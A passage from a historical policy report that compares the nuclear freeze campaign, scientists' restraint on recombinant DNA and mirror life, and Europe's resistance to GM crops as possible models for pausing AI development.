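Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 with plans for a large military build-up, and some in his administration spoke of fighting and winning a nuclear war. The freeze campaign then grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze voted for it. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the rally as the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. Petitions to the American and Soviet governments carried more than 2.3 million signatures.

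That autumn the question was on the ballot in places with about a third of the American electorate, though far fewer people voted on it. A White House file, the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*, contains results compiled by the political scientist Austin Ranney for nine states and the District of Columbia. They total 16.9 million votes, about 58 per cent in favour. Only Arizona voted no. California, where the campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements, approved the freeze by just 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. Average turnout on the freeze was 37.6 per cent, slightly below the 40.2 per cent for all the ballot measures Ranney studied, so the issue did not draw unusually many voters.

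### What the public supported

Five national polls in 1983 found on average 72 per cent in favour of a freeze and 20 per cent against. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE*, drawing on studies of the polls, shows that people wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined it, each side could check on the other, and the two arsenals were roughly equal to begin with. More than 80 per cent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, but similar majorities distrusted the Soviet Union and opposed disarming alone.

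Opponents could therefore accept the goal and deny that the conditions held, without defending the arms race. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) did this the day after the November votes. It argued that the Soviet Union was ahead, with 1.63 times as many missile launchers and bombers, although by its own figures the United States had more warheads, about 9,000 to 7,500. The two arsenals differed enough that either side could find a measure on which it trailed.

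The Heritage Foundation had a better case on verification. Satellites could count missile silos but could not show how many warheads a missile carried or what a factory was making. Herbert Scoville, who headed the Arms Control Association, replied that a total halt is easier to check than a limit, because any activity is a violation. His argument is convincing for missile tests and new silos, which are visible from outside, but less so for warhead production. Checking that would have required inspectors in factories, and the Soviet Union had balked at more than three visits a year to the sites of tremors.

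### Congress

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution. Forsberg had asked for an immediate halt, but the senators asked the two governments to decide "when and how" to achieve one. The House of Representatives rejected a similar resolution that August, voting 204–202 for a substitute that Reagan preferred. After the November elections strengthened the Democrats, the House debated the freeze for more than 40 hours and in May 1983 passed, with 278 votes, an even weaker version that only advised the president. Later that month the House voted to release $625 million for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-led Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

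Voting for the freeze and then for the missile made sense for a member of Congress whose voters feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, because the freeze resolution was not binding. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue, and Reagan won easily. The campaign had spent its money and worn out its volunteers, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group.

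### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based medium-range missiles. Larger cuts in long-range weapons followed in 1991. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits much of this to the freeze campaign and similar movements abroad. In April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader of the time and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met Western campaigners often and said that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

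Wittner overstates the result when he says that the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. The United States tested until 1992 and began deploying a new submarine missile, the Trident II, in 1990.

Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, objects that former members of the movement wrote most of its history, and that even Wittner's more thorough work gives it too much credit. White House papers from 1982 show that officials treated the freeze as an electoral threat. They discussed using abortion to divide Catholic bishops from secular activists, and did not seriously consider the proposal. As early as 1945, Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, so the movement is not needed to explain his later interest in abolition. Peterson finds that the freeze had lost its force before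 the 1984 election and did not influence policy in Reagan's second term. A recession had also helped the campaign earlier by making higher military spending unpopular.

On 23 March 1983, while the House was considering the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the plan took over the campaign's momentum by offering voters another way to escape nuclear war. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence to Reagan in July 1982, partly as an effective reply to supporters of a freeze, and Peterson agrees that the plan was partly a response to the movement. If they are right, one of the campaign's clearest effects on policy was a new weapons programme. Maar still considers the movement effective because it forced the administration to stop talking about winnable nuclear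 wars and rethink its position on arms control. Maar and Peterson therefore disagree more about whether the campaign succeeded than about what happened in 1983.

The timing of the negotiations fits poorly with Wittner's argument. In July 1982, a month after the New York rally, the American and Soviet negotiators on medium-range missiles worked out a private compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Washington and Moscow both rejected it. If public pressure was ever going to soften the American position, it should have done so then. The agreements came years later, when the movement was weak and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

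Protest may still have shaped the INF Treaty indirectly. The treaty's terms were close to the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in November 1981, when huge crowds in western Europe were protesting against new American missiles and the freeze was still a local campaign. According to Peterson, the official behind the zero option expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted a propaganda victory. When Gorbachev accepted something very like it, Reagan could hardly turn down his own offer. On this reading, European protesters deserve more of the credit than American ones. Kemper declines to credit either the protesters or the diplomats alone, and the history of the zero option supports that judgement, since both were needed to turn the proposal into a treaty.

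Better evidence could narrow the dispute. The White House memos that Maar and Peterson quote are mostly about public relations, and one adviser wanted to borrow the word "freeze" to "win the propaganda battle". The memos are good evidence that the movement changed what Reagan's administration said. To show that it changed policy, historians would need instructions to negotiators or National Security Council minutes showing that officials altered an offer because of public pressure at home. If Reagan's own convictions were decisive, similar proposals should appear in private papers from before March 1982. For Gorbachev, records of closed Soviet meetings would be better evidence than his public tributes to Western campaigners, whose goodwill he was trying to win. Wittner's case would be stronger if those records showed Gorbachev citing the movements as a reason to make concessions, and weaker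 if they showed him dwelling on the cost of the arms race.

### Mass support and the second government

Forsberg's decision to ask for a mutual halt won the campaign majority support, but it also meant that American voters could not bring about the freeze by themselves. They could tell their president to propose one, but they could not make the Soviet government agree, and it tolerated no independent movement of comparable size that might press it to. Nor could they give either side a way to inspect the other's factories. The campaigners of 1963 had also needed Soviet consent, but by then the two governments had found a smaller agreement that each could verify from its own territory and that let their weapons laboratories keep working.

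Public pressure had more effect on decisions that Congress could make alone. Reagan's national security adviser Robert McFarlane later recalled fearing that the freeze would undermine support in Congress for new weapons. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted, although a long quarrel over where to put them also contributed. Scientists also found a way around part of the verification problem. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had sued the EPA over lead, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up American earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site.

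Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. American tests ended only in 1992, when Congress passed a moratorium. Hatfield, who had introduced the freeze resolution ten years earlier, co-wrote it. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had already stopped testing.

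## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: restraint by scientists

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were worried about their own experiments, which they could stop themselves, whereas supporters of the nuclear freeze had to persuade two governments to stop. The biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives such DNA copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the new gene encodes.

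When scientists called for restraint in recombinant DNA research, nobody had fallen ill from it, and nobody knew whether anyone would. The same is true of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. In 2024, a group of scientists asked the world not to create them.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists feared that they might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or put cancer-causing genes into harmless ones. *E. coli*, the usual host, lives in the human gut, and the laboratories were in the middle of cities. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. According to *Historical Analogues That Can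 Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), Berg later wrote that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. Nearly all were life scientists, but the organisers also invited lawyers, journalists and officials, and the Soviet Union sent five scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, while the most dangerous experiments should still wait. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had all signed the 1974 letter, but they voted against the recommendations, as Loke notes in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*.

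In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines for the scientists it paid. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed | Example of DNA that required it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench | Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* |
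| P2 | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Most plants |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, so that air flows in | Most mammals |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers on the way out | Monkeys, apes and people |

The requirements were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans, because such DNA is more likely to carry a virus that can infect people.

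The second barrier was biological. For riskier DNA, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that at most one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spilled millilitre could leave about ten survivors, and a spilled litre about 10,000. A weak strain therefore reduced the need for a secure building but did not remove it. For primate DNA, the guidelines let a laboratory use P3 containment instead of P4 if tests in animals or people had confirmed that its strain was weak enough.

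### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. The day NIH announced its guidelines, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held an evening public hearing on the research. He argued that the public should take a major part in the debate because everyone could be affected. The city halted the riskier experiments, appointed a review board of residents, and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules the council would accept.

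*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their plans to people outside the field, and held debates on rival safety proposals. In February 1977 the council adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Groups in six other university towns and cities, including Ann Arbor and Berkeley, drew up their own local rules.

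Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and according to Issues in Science and Technology, the public process built the trust this required. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so it is safer to conclude only that strict local rules did not drive the industry away.

### How the rules loosened

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, none of which passed. Several would have extended the NIH rules to companies. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and by then they had better evidence about the risks. Specialists in infectious disease met that June in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not readily become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists later put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the DNA in this form was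 far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The rules on recombinant DNA became looser as evidence of safety came in, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which became stricter as evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew. The campaign produced effective action, because laboratories changed what they did. It is doubtful that this prevented any harm, since the feared danger turned out to be small.

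### What made the pause possible

The pause required very little sacrifice from anyone. It covered two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months before scientists at the Asilomar meeting replaced it with precautions. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders knew one another. No company had a product to protect. Boyer helped found Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, in April 1976, and its first drug, human insulin, did not reach American patients until 1982.

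NIH enforced the agreement through its grants. A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory, and the university could lose the grants of its other staff. Fear of outside regulation and lawsuits also helped. According to Loke, a large motive for the Asilomar meeting was to prevent such regulation, and lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that an accident could lead to lawsuits.

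A later attempt at restraint was less successful. From 2015 leading scientists asked colleagues not to create babies from gene-edited embryos. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the first such babies. Vermeer points out that other researchers had known of the project and did not stop it. The scientist had also broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. A norm that nearly everyone accepts can slow a whole field without preventing one determined person from breaking it.

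### Criticism of Asilomar

The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda because they wanted to settle laboratory safety in under four days and thought these subjects would make agreement impossible. Vermeer attributes the lack of consensus in the later dispute over embryos partly to ethics, which gives their view some support. But leaving out weapons meant that nothing agreed at Asilomar applied to germ warfare. The Soviet Union, whose delegates joined the consensus, was then secretly starting a large programme to develop biological weapons through genetic engineering.

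Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own case. Senator Edward Kennedy, who later sponsored the freeze resolution, complained in 1975 that scientists had both imposed and lifted the pause, although the decision affected everyone. The people at Asilomar knew the most about the risk, but they also had the most to gain from continuing the research. Nobody has shown that this interest made them lenient, and the 1976 rules now look too strict. The residents of Cambridge, whose careers did not depend on the research, also allowed it, but they added inspections that the scientists had not proposed.

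### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, but chemists might eventually build one.

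The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and a detector that fits one form may not fit its mirror image, much as a right-hand glove does not fit the left hand. Enzymes also have trouble cutting up mirror proteins. Immune cells normally display fragments of an invader's proteins to one another to start antibody production, so without fragments the body may make few antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply.

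Mirror bacteria might also thrive outdoors. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could do the same. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. The evidence is indirect because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. It comes from experiments on mirror proteins and reasoning about immunity.

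### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, but public agencies kept funding the work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, as Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror*. Some of the 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* had themselves had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group were sceptical of the risk at first.

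Unless strong evidence of safety appears, Adamala and colleagues recommended that:

- nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to pay for it
- governments and funders should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a full set of mirror proteins
- they should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA
- work on individual mirror molecules for medicine, and most work on building ordinary cells, should continue without new restrictions.

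The 2024 group rejected the remedy that had worked in 1976. A mirror bacterium could be weakened as the NIH strains were, but anyone who obtained it could fairly easily reverse the change, and high-security laboratories have accidents. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria at all, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had asked how to do their research safely.

### The response by late 2026

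The main demand required scientists to give up almost nothing, and they largely met it. Scientists who co-wrote the warning told Ireland that they believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Think Global Health. Several American funders ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. In February 2026 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was still disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium.

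The strongest government action came on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to a broader ban on making germs more dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report such work when someone else pays for it. But according to another footnote, stopping every American organisation from doing this work would require a new law. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

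No government had banned mirror life research by law as of September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter controls on dangerous germs. He thought the new American policy on high-risk pathogen research might prove too loose or too strict in practice.

### The dispute over related research

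Hardly anyone defends making mirror bacteria, but people disagree about the steps that lead towards them, especially making a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version could produce large numbers of mirror proteins for drug research, and it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make.

Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in Hangzhou has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, argued in *Nature* that limits on such research are premature. The laboratory needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, while a cell needs hundreds to thousands of components, many not yet described. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them mildly. Zhu proposes waiting until scientists have built an ordinary self-reproducing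 cell from biological parts, since a mirror cell would be much harder to build and governments would still have time to act.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject this kind of plan because they see few reliable early warnings and no way to undo the first success. The disagreement is partly technical. Adamala and colleagues think that scientists might convert an ordinary bacterium step by step into a mirror one, which could bypass Zhu's checkpoint. Zhu replies that there is too little evidence that this would work. If Zhu is right, the checkpoint is reasonable, but a mistake would do far more harm than delaying some drug research.

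Others doubt the danger itself. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is offering grants to test both points without a mirror organism. Its computer simulations, however, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work.

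Even people who accept the danger complain that the 2024 warning set no usable limit on research. Evans et al. (2025) note that readers could take it to permit everything up to the last easy step, or to forbid anything that might someday help create mirror life. Professional opinion was unsettled in late 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that when organisers asked workshop participants whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 42 per cent were unsure, 31 per cent said no and 27 per cent said yes.

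### How far scientists' restraint can reach

The biologists of 1974 paused recombinant DNA experiments that they could already do. Mirror life is probably 10 to 30 years away, an estimate that Glickstein (2026) repeats in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Acting this early means that almost nobody has to give up work in progress. But it also makes it harder to determine how large the risk is, because the decisive test would require making a mirror bacterium. For recombinant DNA, NIH could test weakened bacteria and relax its rules.

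Companies have more at stake now than in 1974, though mostly in mirror molecules. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A firm can therefore support a ban on mirror bacteria and lose nothing. Its interests may conflict with the campaign's over the mirror ribosome. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and drug-company founder quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, has already warned against restricting research too early.

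Limits on mirror life are easier to enforce in one respect than limits on recombinant DNA, which needed only benchtop equipment. Making mirror life within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost $3.8 billion and took about 13 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Few organisations could pay for a project that large, and even fewer could keep it secret. But the price will fall as chemistry improves, and no single funder has as much control over today's laboratories as NIH had over American biology in 1976. Kalra and colleagues conclude that prevention depends on engaging China.

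Scientists restrain one another through grants, journals and reputation, which matter much less to a company with private investors. Even inside universities, competition strained the recombinant DNA rules. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and then had to destroy the results and start again. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, wrote in a 2004 book that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in the 1970s, because the field had grown and commercial pressure had made it more competitive.

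Once companies lead a field, scientists can still say where research becomes dangerous and persuade their colleagues to stop there, but only a law can bind a firm that disagrees. Such a law need not burden firms much. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories there a few years later.

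## Genetically modified crops in Europe

By the mid-1990s, companies were selling seeds made with the recombinant DNA methods whose use biologists had briefly paused in 1974. A genetically modified (GM) crop contains a gene that scientists have inserted, usually from another species. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, gave soya a bacterial gene that lets the plant survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Another gene, from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), makes maize produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars.

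American farmers took up both crops within a few years. European governments had stopped approving new GM crops by 1999, although nobody had shown that any of them had made anyone ill. Europe grows about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year and the United States more than 70 million, according to Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023).

### From the first shipments to the moratorium

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

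Two weeks after the announcement, the European Union (EU) approved imports of Monsanto's soya. The first shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, and Greenpeace activists met them at the ports. More than half of processed foods contained some soya ingredient, so shoppers could hardly avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Press coverage of GM crops became much more hostile, although neither Dolly nor mad cow disease had anything to do with them. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of the public opposed rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

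In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a Bt maize that most member governments had declined to support. Austria banned it the next month, and Luxembourg soon followed. Both used a clause that let a country suspend an approved product if the country had evidence that the product was dangerous.

The British frozen-food chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. That August the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion, but by then newspapers had covered the story widely. By the summer of 1999 most large British supermarkets had followed Iceland, as had the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé.

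In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approval by the governments needed 62 of their 87 votes, and these five held 30, enough to block it. The Commission could legally approve crops without that majority, as it had done with the maize in 1997, but it stopped doing so. Under this de facto moratorium, the EU approved no new GM crop from late 1998 until May 2004.

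### Why the supermarkets gave way

Friends of the Earth and other groups aimed leaflets and publicity at the supermarkets. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brands, so angry customers knew whom to blame. Changing suppliers also cost the chains little. If soya makes up 2 per cent of the cost of a packet of biscuits, and guaranteed non-GM soya costs a tenth more, the biscuits cost only 0.2 per cent more to make. Shoppers gave up nothing they would notice, because the first GM crops made farmers' work easier but did not make food taste better.

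Unlike the countries in the earlier payoff table, the supermarkets had little reason to keep selling genetically modified food while others stopped. The first chain to stop could win customers from its rivals, and each chain that stopped made those still selling it more conspicuous.

EU rules of 1997 and 1998 required labels on many foods containing GM soya or maize. Labels alone did not put people off. From February 1996 two British chains sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well until the wider controversy began. Once the public was hostile, however, labels showed customers which products to avoid, and many manufacturers changed their recipes so their products would not need them.

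The supermarkets acted after the first national bans but before the EU-wide moratorium, so they reinforced a political retreat that had already begun. Farmers also joined environmental groups, consumer bodies and churches in opposing GM crops. European farmers grew little soya and had little need for Monsanto's product, while small and organic producers feared dependence on patented seed and the spread of GM pollen into their fields. Some activists also destroyed trial plots, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

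### The same crops in the United States

By 1999 about half of the soya American farmers planted was GM. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label unless they differed materially from ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods were GM. The United States had no case of mad cow disease until 2003, and Americans generally trusted their food regulators.

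The United States had a food scare about a GM crop in 2000, when campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a Bt maize approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products and the maker withdrew the seed, but farmers kept planting more of other GM crops. Europe's campaign succeeded after scares about BSE in cattle and Dolly the cloned sheep, while the American campaign gained little from a scare about GM maize. A focusing event therefore seems to matter more for how it affects trust in regulators than for what it proves about the technology.

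Two GM crops failed in the United States. Monsanto stopped selling GM potatoes after McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers in 2000 that they did not want them. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because farmers feared that European and Japanese customers would refuse all American wheat. In both cases, pressure from a few large buyers was enough, without a label, a new law or a collapse of trust in regulators. This is the best evidence that supermarkets mattered in Europe. Distrust and labels probably worked mainly by convincing the supermarkets that they would lose customers.

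Political institutions also differed. Harrison points out that European decisions lay with national governments, which responded to public opinion more than the American regulator did, and that Green parties had joined the governing coalitions in France and Germany. A European campaign could win over one government, such as Austria's or France's, and then use that country's vote in the EU. American campaigners had to persuade federal agencies that covered the whole country. Europe and the United States differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the outcome.

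### The trade dispute and the national opt-outs

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that six countries had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

Winning the trade case changed little in European fields or shops. The EU had already resumed approvals under new rules, which required a label on any food with more than 0.9 per cent GM material in an ingredient. A trade ruling could oblige governments to process applications, but supermarkets could still refuse to stock the products.

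Most later approvals covered imports. The EU buys about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, as animal feed. Farmers would find that feed expensive to replace, and meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need no GM label. The campaign thus had the least effect where avoiding GM crops was expensive and shoppers could not tell that they had been used.

Governments continued to disagree about growing GM crops, and in 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out within months. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a Bt maize grown mostly in Spain.

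### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered plants bred this way. After eight years of argument, the EU adopted a separate law for them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules continue until then.

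The law divides plants obtained by certain "new genomic techniques" (NGT) into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the main differences.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Limited, and possible through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Officials verify the category | Risk assessment and authorisation |
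| GM-style labelling | Seed only | Seed and food |
| National bans on growing | No special right to ban | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter the first category. The soya and maize that started the dispute had these traits. Even GMWatch, a campaign group that opposes the new law, acknowledges in *Review 606* that the industry has not rolled back the restrictions on older GM crops.

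The alliance of the 1990s has partly broken up. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farm organisations and co-operatives across Europe, called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Organic producers still object, and BIO AUSTRIA (2026) wants the Austrian government, which voted against the law, to support a legal challenge by Slovakia. A group led by German organic plant breeders has brought a second case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. If the law survives, NGT-1 food will carry no label, so shoppers will find it harder to refuse it as they refused GM food in the 1990s. They could still buy organic food, but that usually costs more.

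### Harrison's estimate

Charlie Harrison studied the protests against GM crops as a possible model for a pause in AI development. Powerful companies expected large profits from the crops, as they do from AI, and no disaster had demonstrated the danger. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature about GM crops, surveyed six expert historians, and drew comparisons from much shorter studies of other technologies.

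Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the chance of a moratorium was 80 per cent with the protests, for example, it would have been 30 to 50 per cent without them. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

An earlier version of the study measured influence as 100 per cent minus the probability of the event without protests. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that an event can happen without having been certain to happen, and Harrison accepted the point and revised the text. In the example above, a 40 per cent chance without protests would give an influence of 60 points under the earlier definition, but only 40 under the current one.

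Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests, and warns that causation is hard to show in social science. The study examines whether protests work, not whether their goals are desirable. Harrison sees important differences between GM crops and AI. GM crops had little military or geopolitical importance, and European governments could restrict them without a global treaty. Boycotts looked less promising against AI companies, which in 2023 were spending heavily without expecting quick profits. Harrison concludes that an American pause was possible but unlikely in the short run, chiefly because it had few political allies.

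Europe's moratorium on GM crops counts as effective action because it changed what farmers grew and what shops sold. But its success was more limited than it appears from planting figures alone, because Europe imports large amounts of GM crops for animal feed.

### Whether the campaigners were right

The European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects in 2010 and concluded that GM crops are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Because Europe had refused most GM food, the National Academies committee could compare long-term health records from North America, where people had eaten it since the 1990s, with records from western Europe, where they had eaten much less. It found no pattern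 of extra disease in North America. Such comparisons cannot exclude very small effects, but they are strong evidence against the fears of 1999.

Among campaigners' other objections, the ecological one has some support. In British trials whose results were published in 2003, researchers sowed half of each field with a herbicide-tolerant GM crop and half with an ordinary variety. The GM halves of beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer butterflies and fewer of the weed seeds that birds eat, while the GM halves of maize fields had more of both. The differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop rather than from the inserted gene. In the United States, heavy reliance on the weedkiller glyphosate has also led to weeds that survive it.

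Opponents of the 2026 law put similar weight on economic harm. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* lists, among other grounds, the contamination of GM-free crops, whose growers would bear the cost, and patents that could concentrate the seed market. *Gentechnik* (2026), by the Austrian environmental group GLOBAL 2000, also objects to corporate control of seed. Feeding studies cannot resolve these objections. But patents and market power are also problems with some conventional seeds, and governments could address them through patent and competition law without restricting a breeding method.

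Europe also gave up benefits by refusing the crops. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones, so European farmers probably gave up less than these averages suggest.

The campaign won because people distrusted regulators, a few companies controlled what reached the shops, and those companies could change suppliers cheaply. None of these conditions depended on whether GM food was dangerous. Supermarkets withdrew the products in response to their customers, and would have had the same reasons to do so if the fears had been correct.

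## Landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Only governments and armies can give up a weapon, whereas European shoppers could refuse GM food themselves. In the 1990s campaigners twice persuaded many governments to ban a weapon. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. In 1997 most of the world's governments agreed to ban antipersonnel mines, which armies had already laid by the million. Since 2013 some of the same organisations have campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but they have not yet won a treaty.

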